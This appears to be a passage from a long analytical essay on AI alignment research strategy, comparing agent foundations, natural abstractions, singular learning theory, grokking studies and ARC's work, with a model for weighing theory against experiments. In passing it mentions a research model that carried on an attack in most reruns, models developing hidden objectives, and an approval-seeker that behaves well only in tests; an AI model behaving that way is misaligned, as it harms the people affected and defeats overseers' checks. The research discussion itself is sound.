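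Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds would arrive at many of the same ones. He calls such concepts natural abstractions. If he is right, people could find their own concepts inside an alien mind and direct that mind toward those concepts.

In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result that makes part of this idea precise. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a concept that summarizes something about them. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

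- Once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent.
- Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone.

For example, let *X*₁ be the first thousand rolls of a weighted die and *X*₂ the next thousand. The weighting meets both conditions almost exactly. Someone who knows the weighting learns nothing more about the later rolls from the earlier ones, and either set alone is enough to estimate the chance of a six to within a percentage point or two.

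Now suppose another mind makes the same predictions about the rolls but uses its own variable *M*, which also makes the two sets independent. Then, in the exact case, *M* must determine the weighting. Once *M* has a fixed value, *X*₁ and *X*₂ vary independently. But Λ can be computed from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone. If Λ could still vary, seeing *X*₁ would reveal Λ and therefore something about *X*₂, which would contradict their independence. So each value of *M* allows only one value of Λ, and there is a rule for translating *M* into Λ. A goal stated in terms of Λ could then be restated in terms of *M*, and it would survive the change of ontology.

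Of the three programs, this one deals most directly with the transition, but its conditions are demanding. The two minds have to make the same predictions, whereas a system that had gone through the transition would predict things that people can't. The developers' concept also has to be a natural latent. "Diamond" may well be one, but it is less clear that "what the user would want on reflection" is. Even if these conditions hold, the result guarantees that a translation exists without providing a way to find it inside a large network.

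Soares thinks stable concepts are only the first step, since developers would still have to make a system pursue the concept they found. He doubts that the important concepts are natural enough for the plan to work. He thinks it slightly more likely that interpretability will succeed so completely that people can understand and aim one of the first AGIs, though he considers both outcomes very unlikely. A commenter on his essay adds that people would need to know what format a mind stores its concepts in, and suspects that a great many formats are equally natural.

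### The pace of the work

Soares thinks about three MIRI-supported approaches, including Kosoy's and Garrabrant's, try to solve part of the central problem, as does work on natural abstractions. If Kosoy and Garrabrant succeeded by their own standards, he would expect to understand better how to aim minds in general, including minds that had taken a sharp left turn, but he doesn't expect them to succeed in time. When he gave his estimate of a century, he counted three to six people doing such research.

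A century of work by three to six people is 300 to 600 person-years. Fifty people could do it in six to twelve years if the work divided perfectly, and Soares wonders whether one of fifty might find the key to the problem. Whether the work can be divided is disputed. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Soares has argued that adding more researchers to the same alignment program doesn't help much. Kosoy answers that her program has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel.

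Kosoy's own record gives some idea of the pace. In April 2023 she listed dozens of research directions, including the computational cost of learning with partial hypotheses. She and Pathak published their answer for one special case in October 2026. A more general theory of regret for such hypotheses, also on her list, took her and Appel about two years. This is respectable progress for a very small group. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her appeal on the funding site Manifund for money to hire a third researcher, raised nothing. She told Petillo that she expected dangerous AI to be decades away. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that her program would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would come in time.

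AI systems that prove theorems could speed up this work. But Altair writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, and a theorem prover can't help much until somebody has chosen the definitions.

### Whether agency has an exact theory

In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, Ngo questioned whether the right definitions exist. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define exactly and rely on everywhere, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is useful too, but its definition becomes messy for real organisms, and biologists can't derive much about a particular animal from it. For example, people debating whether humans maximize fitness couldn't agree on how to measure it. Ngo thinks many people in AI safety treat intelligence like momentum, when it may be more like fitness.

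One commenter cited the history of astronomy to defend the search for exact laws. Early astronomers were wrong to expect planets to move in circles, but the people who eventually found the laws built on their work, not on the view that the heavens were too complicated for mathematics. Ngo replied, in an exchange quoted in the comments on *Agent foundations*, that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically and that astronomers couldn't experiment on them. He argued that people studying what makes startups succeed can experiment, and would probably learn more that way than from elegant equations.

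In his August 2025 essay, Altair uses computer science as a model. Computation works the same way in any material, so once Alan Turing and others had a good definition of it, they could prove important results without experiments. People worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair thinks agents are similar. He argues that people already know the laws behind AI, such as the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and have to work out what follows from them, whereas chemists see a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it.

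An anonymous commenter on the essay points out that people remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that didn't, so computation may be a rare exception. Researchers can also test their ideas on humans and current AI models, which are both partly agentic. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about the first AGI, which Soares himself expects to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess". The commenter also wants a theory to explain which parts of a mind behave like an agent, and doubts that anyone can settle this without examining real minds.

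Another participant, aysja, answered with a list of discoveries that began with pure thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. The first commenter replied that scientists came to rely on such ideas only after testing them.

Both are right about the history, but the reply does more to weaken the case for putting theory first. Theorists may well find the right concepts by thinking. Developers will still want evidence that those concepts fit before they have to rely on them at the transition. For computation, some of that evidence came from mathematics itself. In the 1930s Turing, Alonzo Church and others proposed quite different definitions, which turned out to identify the same functions as computable. Work on regret bounds, proof-based agents and natural latents hasn't similarly converged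 on a single account of agency.

In *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, IanWS (2026) warned that researchers who build theories on top of other theories can end up with something intricate that predicts nothing, and urged them to state their assumptions. In the comments, someone who had lectured on the field asked why nobody had applied its mathematics to language models. The commenter argued that if the mathematics covers any agent, researchers should be able to find out whether Gemini updates its beliefs as Kosoy's theory describes, or whether natural abstractions appear in Claude's weights. The commenter thought that even failure would be interesting, because researchers would learn why the mathematics doesn't fit.

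A defender of the field replied that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and that working on the right problem is worth more, even if the work fails, than solving the wrong one. Others objected that the systems people build now will influence what kind of superintelligence they eventually get. The defender agreed that current models can offer some insight, but pointed out that an AI system might invent a new kind of AI.

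In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, Fernand0 rejects the popular compromise that the field needs more empirical grounding. Fernand0 argues that a self-contained theory of agency, if possible, would need experiments no more than the theory of computation needs physical computers, and that if no such theory is possible, researchers should study something else. Fernand0 accepts that experiments applying the theory could be valuable but doesn't count them as part of it. This is a reasonable way to draw the boundary of a subject, but it doesn't help the argument for theory-first research. That argument depends on whether trained systems satisfy the theory's assumptions, and someone has to find that out, whichever field the work belongs to.

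### How closely trained systems resemble ideal agents

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a push opens a certain door. The observer can have the agent choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, opening the door at most *k* times or opening it more than *k* times. If the agent starts choosing the first goal when *k* reaches about 70, it must in effect have learned that a push works about 70% of the time. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals.

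This comes close to what theorists hope for, because the result covers agents of any design, including neural networks, and applies more strongly to more capable agents. It also gives developers a way to find out what an agent knows without looking inside it. But the theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment and can always return to an earlier state, which rules out traps. It also concerns agents that pursue whatever goal they are given, so it can't show what a system would pursue on its own.

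In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such goals by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. No such scale exists for a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and a single scale fitted their choices better. The models also showed some values that no developer would have chosen, such as placing unequal value on the lives of people from different countries. This is evidence that models become more like ideal agents as they get larger, and that they acquire some goals that their developers did not intend. However, answers to short questions about imaginary outcomes are weak evidence about what the models would do over several hours of work.

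*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, examined how models fail at tasks and found less consistency. They divided a model's errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the simplest version,

average squared error = bias² + variance,

and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose that a system should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, its squared error is 9 and its incoherence is zero, as one would expect of a competent agent with the wrong goal. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, its squared error is still 9 but its incoherence is 100%.

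Hägele and his colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

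Higher incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model is becoming less like an agent. If a larger model reduces bias² from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though it is more consistent and far more accurate. A model that rarely fails could still be dangerous if its remaining failures are coherent. But the results count against the assumption that capable systems will soon be close enough to ideal agents for theorems about ideal agents to predict what they do on long tasks.

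One research model in the break-ins of 2026 showed such inconsistency. It stopped its attack, but in Anthropic's reruns it usually carried on. An ideal agent with a fixed goal would normally make the same choice each time. To predict how often this model would stop, a theory would have to describe the mixture of tendencies that training left in it.

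## Theories of how neural networks learn as an alternative

Researchers can study training itself, instead of ideal agents, to find out what tendencies it leaves in a model. The forum author NickGabs recommended this in September 2023 in *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*. NickGabs thinks a sharp left turn is fairly unlikely, but expects catastrophe mostly in futures where techniques found by trial and error stop working, and wants research that would still help in those futures. The science of deep learning uses experiments and mathematics to look for general laws of how neural networks learn. If such laws exist, and if AGI turns out to be a neural network, those laws would outlast any particular alignment technique.

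### How much a theory should assume

Researchers can observe only present systems, so their conclusions about future ones depend on what they assume the two have in common. A stronger assumption lets them prove or measure more, but it is more likely to be wrong. For example, a technique tuned on the chatbots of 2023 may depend on details that later systems lack. Agent foundations research assumes only that future systems will be agents of some kind, which NickGabs considers too little to support useful results. The proposed compromise is to assume that future systems will be neural networks trained by gradient descent. This assumption may even be safer than assuming ideal agents, because researchers disagree about whether capable systems will behave like them.

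Appel and Kosoy's regret bound assumes little, so even a modest task can require an impractical number of attempts before the bound is informative. Real networks learn from far less experience because they have inductive biases, meaning that their design and training favor some solutions over others. A theory of these biases would be directly relevant to premise 2, since many goals fit the same training record and the biases determine which one the network learns. NickGabs concedes that such a theory can't establish what goal an AI system should ideally have.

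One of NickGabs's examples, the quantization model of neural scaling, is relevant to premise 1. In this model, networks learn many separate skills, the most useful first, and their usefulness follows a power law. Suppose the *k*-th skill reduces the training loss by 1/*k*². After *n* skills, the loss still to be removed is about 1/*n*. The first skill accounts for 61% of the total improvement and the hundredth for about 0.006%, so the loss falls smoothly even if the network learns each skill abruptly. NickGabs infers that a simple core of intelligence is unlikely to appear late in training, because if it were small enough to learn quickly and useful nearly everywhere, the network would have learned it early.

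This is a reasonable argument against a late jump, but it ranks skills by how much they reduce the training loss. Situational awareness might barely help a model predict text but matter a great deal once the model acts on its own. A skill that is useful only in combination with others would also rank low until the network had learned them. NickGabs presents the theory as a plausible hypothesis that other researchers dispute.

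Theories that assume gradient descent would help least if the transition came about in some other way, such as through notes that a model keeps. A theory of training might describe how the model responds to a given set of notes, but predicting which notes will accumulate over months of work would require another theory. If the architecture changed, findings about particular parts of today's networks would probably not carry over, but a law about fitting any large model to data might.

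### Grokking

The standard example of this kind of research is the study of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later, fairly suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 100 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

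The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. If 113 steps make a full circle, 50 becomes 159.3° and 100 becomes 318.6°. They add up to 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°, the angle for 37. To score a possible answer *c* to the question *a* + *b*, the network adds up terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

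for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term is largest when *c* is correct. A single slow wave, with *k* = 1, would barely distinguish 37 from 38, because their angles differ by only 3.2°. At *k* = 42 they differ by 134°, and only the correct answer scores the maximum on all five waves. When the researchers deleted everything else from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. Deleting any of the five made it much worse.

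This knowledge let the researchers track the learning behind the sudden rise in accuracy with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five key frequencies, and it shows how far the general method has developed. Excluded loss is the network's error on the training questions when it can't use those frequencies. Excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memory, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies.

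| Passes through the data | Inside the network | On new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes answers and leaves the key frequencies unused | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall as the general method forms | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers disappear | Sudden improvement |

The general method was therefore in place before anyone could have detected it from the network's answers. Weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller, then removed the memorized answers, because the general method does the same job with smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since traced the whole process in two-layer networks, and also describes three stages in which weight decay removes what the final method doesn't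 need.

Grokking is good evidence that an abrupt change in behavior can have gradual and measurable causes. But Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by analyzing the finished network, so someone watching the first run would not have known what to measure. They note that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures apply only to this task, and that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

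To do the same for a frontier model's goals, researchers would have to know how a network represents goals before a dangerous one appeared. They would also need something to check their account against. For addition, they could test every possible question, but nobody has a list of every situation in which a goal matters and the right action in each. They could study how a bad goal forms in a model organism, then look for the same signs in a larger model. Nanda and colleagues found grokking with other prime numbers and network designs, which is a little encouraging, but goals might form differently in a larger model.

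### Singular learning theory

A more general theory would explain, without a separate analysis of each task, why a network switches from one solution to another. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, if a neuron never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

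The theory measures this freedom with the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. If the data determine all *d* weights of a model, λ is *d*/2. If a model has two weights that matter only through their sum, λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A solution with a lower λ is simpler, in that its weights can be specified less precisely.

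An ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, prefers the region with the lowest free energy,

*F*ₙ ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the loss of the best solution in the region. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes complexity. Since the first grows much faster with *n*, a complex but accurate solution eventually wins. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50.

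| Training examples | *F* of simple solution | *F* of complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 445 |
| 40,000 | 4,506 | 4,530 |
| 45,000 | 5,057 | 5,036 |

The probability of a region is proportional to *e*^(−*F*), so small differences in *F* greatly change which region is more likely. At 40,000 examples, the simple solution is more than 20 billion times as likely as the complex one. At 45,000, the complex solution is about 2 billion times as likely as the simple one. The switch lowers the loss by only 0.01, but the learner now uses a different method, which may behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a choice between such regions.

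Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, hopes that the theory will let researchers anticipate a sharp left turn by working out how a model's abilities and values each generalize. He also wants to use it to choose training data, because he sees every practical alignment technique as an ordinary training method with different data. In his view, controlling what a model becomes therefore requires knowing which data produce which internal structure. *Patterning* (2026) focuses on choosing between solutions that fit the data equally well but differ in λ. With a million examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 is favored by about a million to one. This preference would help developers if the intended goal were the simpler solution, but would make their task very hard if it weren't.

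Companies train networks by gradient descent, which is not an ideal Bayesian learner. Hoogland acknowledges this and proposes deriving predictions for the ideal learner, then checking them on real networks. The theory is also best developed for small changes. If developers slightly increase the share of computer code in the training data, a quantity called a susceptibility gives a first estimate of how the model's behavior will shift. Larger changes require further correction terms, and he hopes that only a few will be needed. Developers would most need such estimates for the transition, but it would be a very large change, so the estimates would be least reliable there.

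### Tests on language models

Mathematicians can't calculate λ exactly for large networks. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds. For language models, researchers estimate λ by randomly disturbing the weights and recording how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) sets out this procedure for transformers. Researchers have applied such methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion, but nobody had an independently identified mechanism in models of that size to compare the estimates with.

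Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model, matches closing brackets to opening ones. They identified 26 of its 144 components as the mechanism by interfering with the model. For example, when they removed the information about which brackets were still open, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size hardly changed it. They then asked whether removing the components whose weights mattered most by singular learning theory's measure also did the most damage.

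In the fully trained model, the two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues also tracked a simpler measure, the steepness of the loss around a component's weights, across 154 training checkpoints. Changes in this measure had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from removing that component. They correlated almost as strongly, at 0.50, with changes in the damage from removing a typical component, so the measure mostly followed a trend across the whole model. Two other measures were more specific to individual components.

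This was also a favorable test, since matching brackets has known rules and right answers. Even so, the methods now run on models large enough to be interesting, and Ji and colleagues found a way to improve them. The usual estimation procedure moved weights by several times their own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the results did not describe the region close to the trained weights.

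### Predicting failures that nobody has seen

Christiano's organization, ARC, wants a theory of trained networks that doesn't depend on people being able to read them. ARC plans to find explanations of why a network behaves well in training, use them to predict where it would stop behaving well, and train the network to avoid those failures. An explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, because an algorithm would use it. Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, estimates in *Returning to ARC* a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

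Testers usually estimate how often a model fails by trying it on a sample of inputs, which works badly for rare catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe the catastrophe. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability with about three million samples in total.

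ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't yet defined formally. Roughly, a mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a program outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling would put its average output at about 1. A mechanistic estimate that started from an average of 0 would take those hundred outputs into account but stay at 0 for all other inputs until the program's structure gave a reason to change it. This matters for the approval-seeker in the earlier example, which chose well in every test because option C was never available.

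ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computing time, given a short enough explanation of the network. The conjecture covers every setting of the network's weights. In practice, the explanation also has to be found, and ARC expects to do this by watching training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's finished weights were like that, studying them would be hopeless, but each piece of structure might still be recognizable as training added it.

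Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm describes the distribution of the inputs by its mean, its spread and further statistics of its shape, then calculates how each layer changes them. They proved that, for a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the algorithm reaches a sufficiently small error ε in time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

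The results on rare events are closest to ARC's purpose. Using roughly as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of about two in a million to within 30%. That many samples would nearly always contain no such event, so sampling would estimate the probability as zero.

However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and ARC has made far less progress with trained ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully explained one with 10 parameters, deriving its error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights alone. The largest network it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not yet been able to explain one with 432, and would count estimating its performance as accurately as sampling does as a major breakthrough.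 ARC's standard is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues applied to their much larger network, because ARC requires an explanation to yield an accurate estimate of performance.

ARC says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". It also needs a way to handle real-world inputs and a definition of good behavior. Christiano thinks it is less than 50% likely that finding explanations for networks is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually early for a theoretical alignment program.

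UK AISI helped pay for Wu and colleagues' work through its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists questions on which the institute wants progress, several of them directly about the transition. One is whether researchers can map the different solutions that training may reach and detect early which one a model is approaching. Another is whether some measurable statistic rises when a model develops a hidden objective, and at what model size this would happen. AISI knows of no earlier work on that question. AISI also asks how quickly models forget safety training as they learn new things, and whether anyone can prove a limit on the rate. Finally, it wants early warnings of sudden changes in models that keep learning after deployment, which would cover some of the learning that theories of initial training leave out.

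### Whether neural networks are too narrow a subject

Agent theorists such as Kosoy object that the theory should be more general than any one architecture, since AGI may not come from deep learning. A commenter on NickGabs's essay argues more specifically that human values have to survive two changes. The first is when a trained network becomes more intelligent than any person. The second is when that network builds another system, which might be a hand-written search program or something that learns by the same rule as the human brain. A theory of gradient descent covers only the first change, and the commenter thinks halting progress before the second would be just as hard as halting it now.

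Christiano's experience is a partial reply. In 2016, before transformers existed, he described how a large neural network with memory, attention and reinforcement learning might reach human-level thinking. He thinks this describes AI in 2026 well, and he expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be smaller than those of the past ten years. He also now thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods like ARC's.

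Another reply is that a theory of neural networks only has to get people safely through the first change, since trustworthy AI systems could then help with the second. But those systems would have to judge successors more capable than themselves, the problem MIRI's researchers studied as Vingean reflection. Learning theory would therefore only postpone the need for a theory of agents. Postponing it would still be valuable if the first trustworthy systems could speed up the mathematics and finish it before anyone built the next kind of system.

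The two fields also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Singular learning theory applies to many statistical models besides neural networks, and ARC states its conjecture for every architecture, though each architecture needs its own estimator. UK AISI's agenda includes several of Kosoy's open problems, including a regret bound that allows for traps and for a world that none of the agent's hypotheses describes. UK AISI wants guarantees for learners that can run on the hardware used for the largest models, which would bring Kosoy's program closer to the systems companies build.

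But a more general theory isn't always better. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* argues that the field needs more theory but warns of "elegance traps", in which researchers with a promising early result keep extending their program long after it has stopped producing new ideas or applications. Any of these programs could fall into one. Theorists who study neural networks can at least find out sooner, because they can test their ideas on existing models. Ji and colleagues, for example, learned where their account was incomplete when the correlation in Pythia-1B dropped on ordinary text. Nobody can yet run a similar test on a theory of how superhuman agents choose their successors.

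## How the chance of a jump sets the value of theory

Researchers who work on a theory that nobody can yet test have less time for experiments on existing models. Whether that is a good use of their time depends on the chance of a jump in capabilities that would make empirically tuned techniques fail, and on how much each kind of work would achieve.

### A threshold for the simplest case

Suppose that a funder can pay for one more research program, either empirical or theoretical. Let *p* be the chance of a transition that defeats tuned techniques. In the simplest case, empirical work helps only if there is no such transition, and it then lowers the chance of catastrophe by *e*. Theory helps only if there is one. Let *r* be the chance that the theory is ready in time and applies to the systems companies build, and let *t* be the amount by which it would then lower the chance of catastrophe.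 The empirical program is worth (1 − *p*)*e* and the theoretical one *prt*, so theory wins when

*p* > *e* / (*e* + *rt*).

The threshold depends heavily on *r*, as two invented cases show. In both, *e* is 0.01, or one percentage point, and *t* is 0.1. If *r* is 20%, *rt* is 0.02 and the threshold is one third. If *r* is 2%, *rt* is 0.002 and the threshold is 83%. Two funders who both put the chance of such a transition at 50% would therefore make opposite choices if one put the chance of the theory being ready at 20% and the other put it at 2%.

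Only the ratio of these gains matters, so we don't need to know their absolute sizes. Theory is the better choice when *rt*/*e* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. For Ngo, who gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%, theory would have to be worth four times as much as experiments. For someone who gave it 90%, theory would only have to be worth a ninth as much. Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down, which is closer to what *p* measures than a forecast of a sudden jump would be. At 25%, theory has to be worth three times as much as experiments. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, so success would have to do thirty times as much good as the same effort spent on experiments. A ratio that large is conceivable, because a full solution might remove most of the risk, while one more empirical program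 would remove a small part of it.

### When both kinds of work help either way

The simplest case undervalues both empirical work and theory. Some experimental findings last, as Steinhardt's example of altered images showed, so empirical work may still be useful in a transition. Theory may be useful even without a transition, because trial and error can also fail when harm takes a long time to appear. Wentworth's example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. Testing its effects on people would have taken decades and had to be done on a large scale, and its public use more or less became that test. A better theory of engines wouldn't have revealed the harm, though, so the example favors theory only if the theory covers the relevant subject, which here is lead's effects on people.

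Wentworth also borrows an example from Christiano. Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test different messages and see which ones work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. If alignment is more like helping Bob decide, developers need some understanding of what they are aiming at, even if AI improves gradually.

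Suppose the two programs lower the chance of catastrophe by these amounts, again invented, with the chance that theory is ready already included:

| Program | No such transition | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Theoretical | 0.002 | 0.020 |

Theory is now worth 0.015 more than experiments if there is a transition and 0.008 less if there isn't. It is the better choice when *p* is above 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.015), or 35%, which is close to the one third in the first case. The result changes more in the second case. If theory is worth only 0.002 in a transition and experiments are worth 0.003, theory is worth less with or without a transition, so experiments are the better choice at any value of *p*, even if a sharp left turn is certain.

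Research can also change *p*. A commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that a problem can sometimes be restated so that trial and error works on it. Eliciting latent knowledge is an example, because researchers can test proposed solutions against counterexamples. Another participant agreed that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and said this is why interpretability is valuable. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025) considers a more ambitious version, in which developers start with an AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully iterate toward one that always does, but still calls trying to build a superintelligence this way reckless and likely to fail.

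### Where the danger lies and where effort can reduce it

Wentworth argues for concentrating on futures where trial and error fails because people would probably survive the others anyway. Suppose trial and error has a 30% chance of failing, and the chance of catastrophe is 80% if it fails and 5% if it doesn't. The total chance of catastrophe is then 24% + 3.5%, or 27.5%, and 87% of it comes from the futures where trial and error fails.

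However, a funder needs to know how much of the danger a program would remove. A program that lowered the 80% to 79.5% would reduce the total by 0.15 percentage points. If the same money could lower the 5% to 4%, the total would fall by 0.7 points, nearly five times as much. A commenter made this objection to Wentworth, adding that technical fields usually advance by iteration, so people should expect less from methods that don't use it. Another forum user was betting on Yudkowsky being wrong, reasoning that people are probably doomed if he is right.

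The objection is sound, but in this example even perfect work on the easier futures could remove only 3.5 points of danger, and companies have commercial reasons to fix faults that customers can see. As the easy gains run out, another empirical program achieves less. If the benefit from each field grew with the logarithm of the number of people in it, one more person in a field of 20 would add about fifty times as much as one more in a field of 1,000. Such diminishing returns favor moving some people into theory, even if most should stay where they are. The case for this is weaker if Soares is right that a theoretical program gains little from extra researchers.

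### Buying time for theory

A theory is more likely to be ready in time if AI development slows down. Kosoy told Petillo that if governments succeed in regulating and delaying AI development, "it's only buying us time". She thinks the most important use of that time is to develop theoretical foundations. MIRI judged theory too slow for the time available and has turned to policy and public outreach.

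Kosoy also explains why developers can't stop at systems that are safe because they are weak. Someone else could still build a dangerous system, so she thinks people will need AI systems powerful enough to defend against it. Those systems would have to model the world and make long-term plans better than any human, which takes them far outside what a model learns by imitating people. On this view, delaying powerful systems doesn't remove the need for alignment that generalizes well.

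Suppose a theoretical program has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, and keep *e* at 0.01 and *t* at 0.1. With five years, *r* is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and the threshold for *p* is 51%. With twenty years, *r* is 33% and the threshold falls to 23%. But experimenters would use the extra years too. If the delay doubled the value of the empirical program, the threshold would be 38%, so delay would still favor theory, but by less. If the delay came from a cap, unused training improvements could build up, as Larsen and his co-authors warned, and cause a sudden gain when the cap ends, which would raise *p*.

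The calculation also explains how MIRI could be almost sure that tuned techniques will fail and still put theory aside. A high *p* strengthens the case for theory only if *r* is not close to zero, and the money spent on theory could instead pay for attempts to gain more time. Kosoy, who expects to have more time, can reasonably choose differently while sharing much of MIRI's view of the danger.

### What AI-produced mathematics changes

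AI could raise *r* without any delay if it made theoretical research much faster. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and wrote the proof in Lean. The hypothesis states that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½, so mathematicians had known for 167 years exactly what they wanted to prove. Researchers in agent foundations are still choosing their definitions and have no equally precise statement of "this system's goal is what its developers intended".

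Faster proofs speed up only the proving part of the work. In October, dynomight (2026) estimated in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI made the author about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it could often do in minutes what used to take hours. Finding ideas for theorems and reorganizing the results clearly still took time. If proving takes up a fraction *f* of the work and AI reduces that time to zero, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), so a 50% gain corresponds to *f* = 1/3. Soares's estimate of a century would fall to 67 years if the same fraction of the work were proving, and to ten years if nine tenths were.

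The fraction may be small in a field that lacks definitions. The mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, calls one of his two best results "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. Choosing a definition of agency is among the most open-ended research tasks, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

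People have begun to try AI on agent foundations research. In March 2026 a colleague of David Lorell's answered the forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, writing that Lorell gave something to a language model at least once a day on average. The colleague said the models were good at finding known facts and could occasionally combine a few of them into a dense but conceptually simple proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything new. Someone later asked whether the newer Fable and Sol models were different, and was told that it was not yet clear.

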